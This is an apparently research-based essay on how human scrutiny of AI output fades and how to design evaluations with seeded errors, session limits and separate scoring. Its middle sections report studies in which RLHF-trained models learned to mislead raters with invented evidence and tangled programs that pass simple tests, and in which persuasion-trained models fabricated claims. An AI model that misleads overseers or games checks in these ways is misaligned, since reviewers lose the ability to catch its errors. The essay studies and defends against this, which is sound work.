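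Training in AI doesn't fully protect people either. In a randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors with such training diagnosed written cases with optional advice from a chatbot. The group given only correct advice scored about 85%, while the group given wrong advice on half of the cases scored about 73%.

All the doctors had the training, so the trial can't show how much it helped. The 12-point gap also combines two effects, because the second group received wrong advice and missed some correct advice. A third group with no chatbot would show how much of the gap came from doctors abandoning diagnoses they would have made correctly on their own.

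### AI help that makes people repeat AI errors

AI could also help people check AI. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Many questions resembled AI oversight work, such as judging whether an agent's plan was safe or whether a model was being deceptive. At least three people answered each question under each condition, and the researchers used the most common answer.

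Some people worked unaided, while others saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, in random order, each with a short rationale. In another condition, Google's Gemini divided the question into parts, suggested answers to the parts it was confident about, and left the rest to the person. Shi and colleagues compared people's accuracy on questions that the same model, working alone, had got right or wrong. The last column of the table is derived from their other figures.

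| | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong | Questions the AI got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 76% |
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | 84% |
| Unaided, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 78% |
| Question divided up by Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | 89% |

People with AI help corrected far fewer of the AI's errors, but their overall accuracy barely changed because they did better on questions the AI could already answer. A company that measured only overall accuracy might adopt either kind of help without noticing the loss. The same pattern appeared on a test of unsafe plans by AI agents. Unaided people judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans correctly, compared with 81.2% for people who saw possible answers and 84.9% for those who worked through the parts.

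The comparison was observational, and Shi and colleagues say it doesn't establish that the help caused the differences. The models that helped people also couldn't search the web, while the comparison versions could do so on two of the eight question sets. The drop in corrections is large, but its exact size is uncertain.

The researchers' other data suggest how the help may have misled people. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on one set of questions and 16% on another. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so its wrong answers may have come with more convincing rationales, or people may have found the same mistakes tempting. On a third set, Gemini had filled in every part of the question in 86.5% of sessions, leaving people only its work to review.

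On 12.7% of all questions, unaided people were right and Sonnet was wrong. To preserve more of this human contribution, Shi and colleagues suggest showing people evidence without a verdict, or having them answer before they see the AI's advice.

### How well the views explain the remedies

The failure of general warnings fits the view that people decide almost at once. Recchia's participants knew that the AI made mistakes, yet the research they did mostly strengthened their belief in its answers. But first impressions can't be as fixed as the simplest version of this view implies, because people caught more errors when they got feedback. Programmers caught nearly twice as many defects after seeing their results, and people in Shaw and Nave's experiment rejected twice as many wrong answers when they had feedback and payment.

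The view that checking fades as good results accumulate explains why feedback helps, and why Bahner's participants learned more from seeing failures than from hearing about them. It also gives an estimate of how long renewed checking should last. The person in Guo and Yang's model starts out expecting 70% of outputs to be correct, as firmly as if they had already seen ten, and stops checking when that expectation reaches 90%. If one failure counts as much as five successes, and they notice a mistake after 20 good outputs, just as they would have stopped, they need another 45 good outputs to get back to 90%. If they notice it after 50 good outputs, they need only 15. A mistake should therefore keep people checking for dozens of outputs, but for fewer if the AI already has a long record.

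According to this model, a single good result should make almost no difference. If the AI's first output is a visible failure, the person's trust falls from 70% to 47%, and one correct output raises it to only 50%. Learned trust therefore doesn't explain the drop in caught defects from 50% to 9% well, if that drop is real.

Attention would be a better explanation. In Mackworth's experiment, a phone call in the middle of a dull task sharply improved people's performance, and a visible failure could act the same way. The effect might well wear off within the several minutes one programming task takes. But none of these experiments tested whether a break would help, and tiredness can't easily explain the results of Recchia's second experiment, in which people spread their work over weeks.

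The idea that people weigh effort against benefit best explains the effects of payment and expertise. People asked for less AI advice when they had money at stake, and experts can check with less effort. The idea can also explain why AI help did so little good in Shi and colleagues' study, since a list of plausible answers makes it easier to answer a question without making errors easier to find. But it predicts that people will start checking again when they have enough at stake, and payment alone restored only a little caution in Marcoccia's experiments. Payment can't help much when people don't know that the AI is wrong or how to find out.

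All four views are mainly about whether people check, but several of these results depend on how well they check. Programmers caught more defects after feedback even though they checked no more often, and Recchia's freelancers did hours of research without becoming less sure of wrong answers. People in either position need to know which test or source would expose the error, and they won't learn that from a rest or a larger bonus.

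## Designing evaluations around scrutiny that fades

AI developers often evaluate a model by asking people to rate its output. If raters stop checking before an error appears, their ratings measure how convincing the output is, and a worse model can get a better score. Suppose one model makes an error in 10% of its answers and raters catch half of those errors. If they also approve every correct answer, they approve 95% of its answers. A second model makes an error in 15% of its answers, but its errors read so smoothly that raters catch only a tenth of them, so they approve 98.5% of its answers.

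More harm follows when developers also train models on the ratings, because training then favors whatever raters approve.

### Training on ratings that miss errors

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to earn high predicted ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether this training makes a model's errors more convincing in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, they tried two sources of rewards, one based on people's general preferences between chatbot answers and the other on judgments of similar question-answering. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing two very simple tests.

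Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups were paid more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in overall approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific judgments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
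| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose although the models barely became more accurate, if at all. The raters spent as much time checking after RLHF as before, using the full three minutes on questions and slightly longer on programs (558 seconds versus 540). But the trained models invented better evidence, contradicted themselves less, and wrote tangled programs that passed the raters' own tests. The three-minute limit also made thorough checking impossible, because a typical passage had about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,750 words) and would take about 15 minutes to read.

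Later work has weakened the study considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found that the training process had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the passage. Training could therefore do little except make the arguments sound better. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and made some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup.

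The critics reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human judgments, so they haven't shown that the remaining errors were easy to spot. A model that is right 72% of the time could still be more convincing when it is wrong. They accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, but object that this study provides little evidence about how often ordinary RLHF has that effect.

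In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, while weasel words and empty rhetoric became more common on a test of political neutrality. In a more extreme case, from *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), models earned rewards only for changing a listener's beliefs. With stubborn listeners, one model went from inventing about one claim per game to more than six, and it used false information more often than with neutral listeners. Telling raters to be hard to convince may therefore backfire if nobody checks the facts.

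When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for actual correctness, the models misled people far less often. Developers can't do this for every task, but they can at least find out how many errors their raters miss.

### Planting errors

The design starts with seeded errors, similar to a technique airports have long used called threat image projection. Their scanners insert stored images of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of real luggage. Screeners at a European airport caught 88% of these images (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). At many airports, screeners who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

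Software engineers have used seeded errors to estimate how many real ones remain. The computer scientist Harlan Mills proposed the method in the early 1970s. If reviewers find s of S seeded errors and also find n natural ones, the estimated number of natural errors is

n × S/s

Suppose reviewers find 30 natural errors and 15 of 20 seeded ones. They have found three quarters of the seeded errors, so the 30 are probably about three quarters of the natural ones, which leaves about 10 undiscovered. The estimate assumes that both kinds are equally hard to find.

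The best errors to plant in an evaluation of AI output are probably ones that the model has actually made and that experts or tests later exposed. An evaluator can insert them into drafts that experts have already verified. If there aren't enough, a model can write more. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked a language model for "plausible but incorrect answers" about science articles, then edited these to match the correct answers in format and level of detail. Otherwise, participants might have recognized the wrong answers by their style.

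The evaluator also needs a list of every seeded error so that all of them can be removed from the finished work. Airports take a similar precaution by reinspecting any bag whose X-ray contained a planted threat. They also tell screeners immediately whether they caught the threat. An evaluation of fading scrutiny should hold this feedback until the end, because programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study caught more defects after receiving feedback.

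### Moving the same error around

An evaluation that always puts the error in the same place can't show whether scrutiny fades. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), people used an AI search tool to compare cars, and the difficult comparison always came last, after easy ones. They could have done poorly on it because of the earlier run of good answers, the difficulty of the question, or both.

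Evaluations work better when they use the same error for everyone, vary its position and how much error-free material readers see beforehand, and assign versions at random. For instance, a wrong total could appear on page 2 of a report for some readers and page 18 for others. Half of each group could first read 5 error-free reports, and the other half 50, spread over several days to limit tiredness.

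The sentence with the error should be equally easy to check in both places. A total on page 18 that depends on a table on page 3 takes longer to verify than the same total beside its table, so an evaluator who moves the total should move the table too.

### Setting the error rate

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so a detection rate means little without the error rate used in the test. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) found that changing how often threats appeared changed how much evidence airport screeners needed before raising an alarm. Evaluators should therefore report the error rate with their results, and use the same rate in every group unless they are testing its effect.

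The rate of planted errors or threats varies widely across published studies. Irons and colleagues made 30% of their answers wrong. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a field study of airport screening in which planted threats appeared in about 2.2% of the X-rays. Someone who catches 80% of errors when 30% of items contain one may well catch a smaller share when only 2.2% do.

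One compromise is to run the main comparison with errors in 10% of outputs and give a smaller group outputs with errors in only 2%. If the smaller group catches a much lower share of its errors, the main result overstates how well people catch errors in ordinary work. The evaluator should also report what participants knew about the error rate, since people who know that one draft in ten contains an error have a reason to keep looking.

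### Limiting sessions and logging what people do

European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection, followed by a ten-minute break or a different task. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues write that the limit probably comes from laboratory studies of vigilance, not from research on X-ray screening. In their four-month study, 22 screeners could work for up to an hour at a time. Their detection rate held steady when the workload was low or average and fell only when it was high. An earlier study by Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez found the same pattern. Among screeners who inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, detection dropped from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30.

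The screeners in the four-month study could stop whenever they felt tired, and their sessions averaged about 35 minutes. The hour-long sessions may therefore have come from people who felt unusually fresh. Reading a report is also different from inspecting a suitcase. Still, the results suggest limiting how fast people have to work as well as how long. Sessions of 20 to 30 minutes seem a reasonable starting point for evaluations that don't study fatigue. If the evaluation does study fatigue, the evaluator should assign session lengths at random.

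Logs of time and source use can show changes that don't appear in the detection rate. The screeners decided faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search as a session went on, even when they caught the planted threats. But time is a crude measure, since Wen and colleagues' raters spent at least as long on the more misleading outputs and did worse. The log should also record whether people opened the source, ran the test or redid the calculation that would have exposed the error.

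The results need to include participants who open none of the supporting information. Irons and colleagues discarded responses on articles for which participants seemed not to have used this information, and they replaced participants who seemed not to have used it for two or more of the three articles. That makes sense when comparing different kinds of information, but in a study of fading scrutiny it would remove the people who had stopped checking.

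### Asking for a judgment first

Someone who accepts a correct answer may have verified it or may have already known it. An evaluator can distinguish these cases by asking for a judgment before showing the AI's answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) did this in a study of debate, a method in which AI models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterward. Without the first measurement, an evaluator would see only that the judges did slightly better than guessing between two answers, and would miss the 16.3-point improvement.

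People who give their own answer before seeing the AI's may look harder at an AI that disagrees. The evaluator would then be measuring people who are more careful than the system's ordinary users. One way to check for this is to ask only a random half of the participants for an answer first, then compare the share of errors each half catches. Asking for a judgment on everything in a 20-page report isn't practical, but a reader could estimate two or three important figures from the source data before opening the draft.

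### Scoring right and wrong outputs separately

The study by Irons and colleagues shows why an evaluation needs more than one accuracy score. They asked 162 people to judge 15 answers each, which an AI had apparently extracted from three articles about endangered animals. A third could open the full article, a third saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an AI-written explanation.

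Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But accuracy combines two skills, accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. If C is overall accuracy, A is the share of answers people accepted, and 30% of answers are wrong, then the share of wrong answers they caught is

(C − A + 0.3) / 0.6

and the share of right answers they accepted is

(C + A − 0.3) / 1.4

The first two rows of the table are from the study, and the others follow from its averages.

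| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.35 | 0.07 | 1.15 |

People who saw AI explanations caught about half as many wrong answers as people who saw paragraphs, but their overall accuracy was only 2.3 percentage points lower. Sensitivity, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, was nearly the same in all three groups, so the explanations seem to have mainly made people much more reluctant to object. These estimates are rough because they use group averages and because sensitivity is hard to estimate when people accept nearly every right answer.

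A lower error rate would make overall accuracy even more misleading. If only 1% of answers were wrong and people behaved the same way, accuracy would be about 97% with AI explanations, 91% with the full article and 84% with the paragraphs, so the group that caught the fewest errors would have the highest score.

### How many errors an evaluation needs

Small studies can easily miss a large drop in detection. Suppose an evaluator wants an 80% chance of telling a detection rate of 36.7% from one of 20.6%, as in Shi and colleagues' study, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates and p̄ is their average, each group needs

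n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

judgments of outputs that contain an error. Here p̄ is 28.65%, the top of the fraction is about 3.17 and the bottom is about 0.026, so n is 123.

An evaluator who relied on natural errors would need many more outputs. If 1% of outputs contain an error, 123 errors require about 12,300 outputs per group, or 24,600 in all. Experts would also have to check every output to find the errors. At two minutes each, that would take 820 hours before the evaluation could produce a detection rate. With seeded errors in 10% of otherwise verified outputs, each group needs only 1,230 outputs.

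The figure of 123 assumes that the judgments are independent, as they would be if 123 people each judged one error. Ten judgments by the same person are less informative than ten by different people, because a careful reader will tend to catch most errors and a careless one will tend to miss them. If each person judges m errors, the required number rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the share of the variation in detection that comes from differences between people. In Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues' statistical model, 9.9% of the variation was between screeners. The table uses 0.1.

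| Errors per person | People per group | Errors per group | Outputs per group if 10% contain an error | Outputs per group if 1% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | 123 | 1,230 | 12,300 |
| 5 | 35 | 175 | 1,750 | 17,500 |
| 10 | 24 | 240 | 2,400 | 24,000 |
| 20 | 18 | 360 | 3,600 | 36,000 |
| 50 | 15 | 750 | 7,500 | 75,000 |

Giving each person more errors to judge reduces the number of people needed at first, but soon stops helping. Even with thousands of errors per person, a group would need 13 people. The number may be higher, because the 9.9% comes from trained screeners doing a standard job and is only approximate even for them. Ordinary AI users seem to differ more from one another, since most of Yazan and colleagues' participants either always opened web pages or never did. If ρ were 0.3, a group whose members each judged 10 errors would need 46 people instead of 24.

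Errors also differ in how hard they are to catch. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study caught most of the defects in the easiest task and few in the hardest, so an evaluation with only two or three different errors mostly measures how hard those errors are. It should use dozens, and each should appear equally often in every group.

A company that already employs reviewers can collect the data during ordinary work. If 35 reviewers each read 50 drafts a day, one of which contains a seeded error, they will review 175 seeded errors in a five-day week, which is enough for one group in the table's second row. If natural errors are rare, the error rate is about 2%, which is fairly realistic.

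Testing page position and clean-run length in the same evaluation also requires fewer people. With one error per person, two separate experiments would need 492 people. An evaluation with all four combinations (an error on page 2 or 18, after 5 or 50 clean reports) needs about 248, because every person contributes to both comparisons. Finding out whether a long clean run does more harm on page 18 than on page 2 would take roughly four times as many people, if that extra harm is as large as the separate effects of page position and run length.

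### Highlights and source passages

An evaluation that can measure detection can also test ways to improve it. Spatharioti and colleagues tried highlighting. In their first experiment, 90 people chose the better of two cars for a delivery business by comparing cargo space and length. People with an AI search tool took about 1.6 minutes per choice, and those with an ordinary search engine took 3.4. Both groups did equally well on the easy choices. But the AI tool tended to give the wrong cargo space for one car, and on that choice only 47% of its users were right, compared with 93% of people using the search engine. The two groups rated their tools as equally reliable.

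In the second experiment, 120 people used an AI tool that highlighted numbers in its answers for some of them. Red marked numbers the model had given a probability of 50% or less, and some people also saw green on the rest. On the difficult choice, 26% of people without highlighting were right, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colors. The main drawback was that highlighting took people longer, because most who saw it asked a second question. Among people with highlighting, 15 of 31 followed up in a useful way when the first answer to a full comparison was wrong, compared with 5 of 24 when it was right.

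With only two cars to choose from, guessing would be right half the time, so highlighting brought people back to about chance after the AI had misled them. The conditions also favored highlighting because the researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every question except the first one about the difficult pair. Red was therefore an unusually good guide to errors, and asking again usually produced the right number. If a model were confident but wrong, its error would be green or unmarked, which might make people less likely to check it.

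Source passages don't depend on the model's confidence. In the study by Irons and colleagues, people given three paragraphs of an article took about 13 seconds less per answer than people given the full article, and caught about as many errors. But they rejected 16% of right answers, compared with 9% for people with the full article. Passages seem best for checking single facts, such as where a study took place. For lists and summaries, people tended to do better with the full article, probably because three paragraphs can leave out something important.

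The poor result for AI explanations may not apply to all of them. The researchers asked the model to justify each answer, even the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. People who believed this had good reason to trust what they read. They also couldn't open the article. An explanation that quotes evidence on both sides and links to the article might do less harm.

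### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before accepting an AI's suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. One version showed the AI's suggestion only when people clicked a button. Another made them choose first and then let them change their answer. The third made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or had no AI.

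Overall, forcing significantly reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing explanations immediately, but didn't eliminate that reliance. The most effective versions were also the least liked. Forcing helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need it least. A company that introduces it should expect complaints, and should judge the design by how often people catch wrong suggestions rather than by how much they like it.

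More recent results are mixed. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task along with its draft. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to their mental workload. Asking what would happen if a step changed worked less well, although people thought it was more helpful. Asking both kinds of question was no better than asking about assumptions alone, and may have been worse. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which none of three kinds of cognitive forcing reduced the influence of biased AI recommendations.

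Requiring approval is weaker still, because people can approve something without examining it. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Usable Is Not Enough*, built an AI system for writing literature reviews that won't continue until the researcher approves each stage. After about 15 minutes with it, 35% of 63 users rated their trust in unchecked AI summaries at 4 or 5 out of 5, so the required approvals hadn't persuaded everyone that summaries need checking. The study didn't measure whether users caught errors, and these users may still have checked carefully.

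### Reviewing one claim at a time

Evaluators could also split a long report into separate claims and have people judge each one. If scrutiny fades over 20 pages, different reviewers could take different claims, or one reviewer could take them in random order, so that the last pages don't always get the least attention. Since every claim needs its own verdict, skipped claims would also be visible.

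There is little direct evidence for claim-by-claim review. *AI Watchdog* describes a study in which splitting data analysis into editable goals and assumptions made it easier for people to verify and steer the AI's work. Irons and colleagues' participants judged answers one at a time and caught most of the errors when they had good sources, but the study had no group that read the same facts in continuous text. They were also less accurate on summaries than on single facts, which suggests that smaller claims are easier to check. But people in Shi and colleagues' study corrected fewer of an AI's errors when it had divided a question into parts and suggested answers to some of them. Claim-by-claim review probably works best when reviewers see each claim and its source without a suggested verdict.

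At the speeds Irons and colleagues recorded, a reviewer would need about 23 minutes to check a report with 30 claims against full articles, and 16.5 minutes with selected paragraphs. Those times come from short articles for the general public, so technical reports would take much longer. Checking a random sample takes less time, but if one of the 30 claims is wrong, a reviewer who checks 5 has only a one in six chance of examining it.

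Splitting a report into separate claims also makes errors rarer for the reviewer. If 10% of reports contain one wrong claim out of 30, only one claim in 300 is wrong, so people may miss a larger share of the errors. Somebody still has to read the whole report, because checking claims separately won't reveal what it left out, or a conclusion that doesn't follow from facts that are each correct.

### When seeded errors mislead

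Seeded errors may be easier to find than real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 X-rays with planted threats, and the screeners considered 34% of the images unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects, and others lay where no attacker would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners considered 65% of the images unrealistic when the scanner had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it had placed the threat in a bag. The researchers conclude that detection rates for planted threats probably overstate detection of real ones. But screeners who catch more planted threats also do better on a certification test, so the rates are still useful for comparing screeners.

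An evaluator who seeds an error by changing a figure on page 6 also has to change it everywhere else it appears, such as in the summary. Otherwise the text contradicts itself, which is easier to notice than a subtle error. Before using a set of seeded errors, the evaluator can mix them with natural ones and ask a few experienced reviewers to tell them apart. If the reviewers do no better than guessing, the seeded errors are probably realistic enough.

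Unrealistic seeds would also distort Mills's estimate. In the earlier example, reviewers found three quarters of the seeded errors and 30 natural ones, which suggested that 10 natural errors remained. If those 30 were actually only half of the natural errors, another 30 would remain.

A second objection is that frequent seeding changes the vigilance it is supposed to measure. Airports plant fake threats partly to produce this effect. The planted threats make targets less rare, and *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection* (2020) cites evidence that they improve screeners' attention. Reviewers who know that their drafts contain planted errors may likewise read more carefully during an evaluation than afterward. A lower seeding rate reduces the problem, and comparing two rates shows how large it is. The objection mostly disappears if a company seeds errors permanently,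 because the extra vigilance is then part of its reviewers' ordinary work and the measured detection rate applies to that work.

### Leaving more of the checking to machines

The most practical objection is that the money might be better spent on automatic checks than on more human reading. A program can redo every calculation in a report, the last as reliably as the first, and Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in a test that most people failed. AI can also help people find errors. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes a study in which people who saw AI-written critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites one in which critiques helped raters catch more bugs in AI-written code.

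Automatic checks have the same weakness as human raters if developers train models to pass them. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, two simple automatic tests determined the reward, and the model learned to write programs that looked right but were wrong. Tests kept out of training are safer, but they cover only what someone thought to test.

AI arguments can't fully replace a capable judge. The debates that improved human judgments did not help weaker AI models in the same way. The study is also weaker evidence for lasting benefits to people than it may seem. It reports that the improvement carried over to related topics, but the rise in accuracy there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was far from statistically significant (p = 1.0).

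It makes sense to have machines check whatever they can compute or look up and to save human attention for the rest, but the errors that reach people will then be rarer and probably harder to spot. If 2% of drafts contain an error and an automatic check removes 89% of those errors, a reviewer will see about one error in 450 drafts. A reviewer who reads 50 drafts a day could go nearly two weeks without seeing one, so seeded errors would become almost the only way to tell whether that person was still checking.
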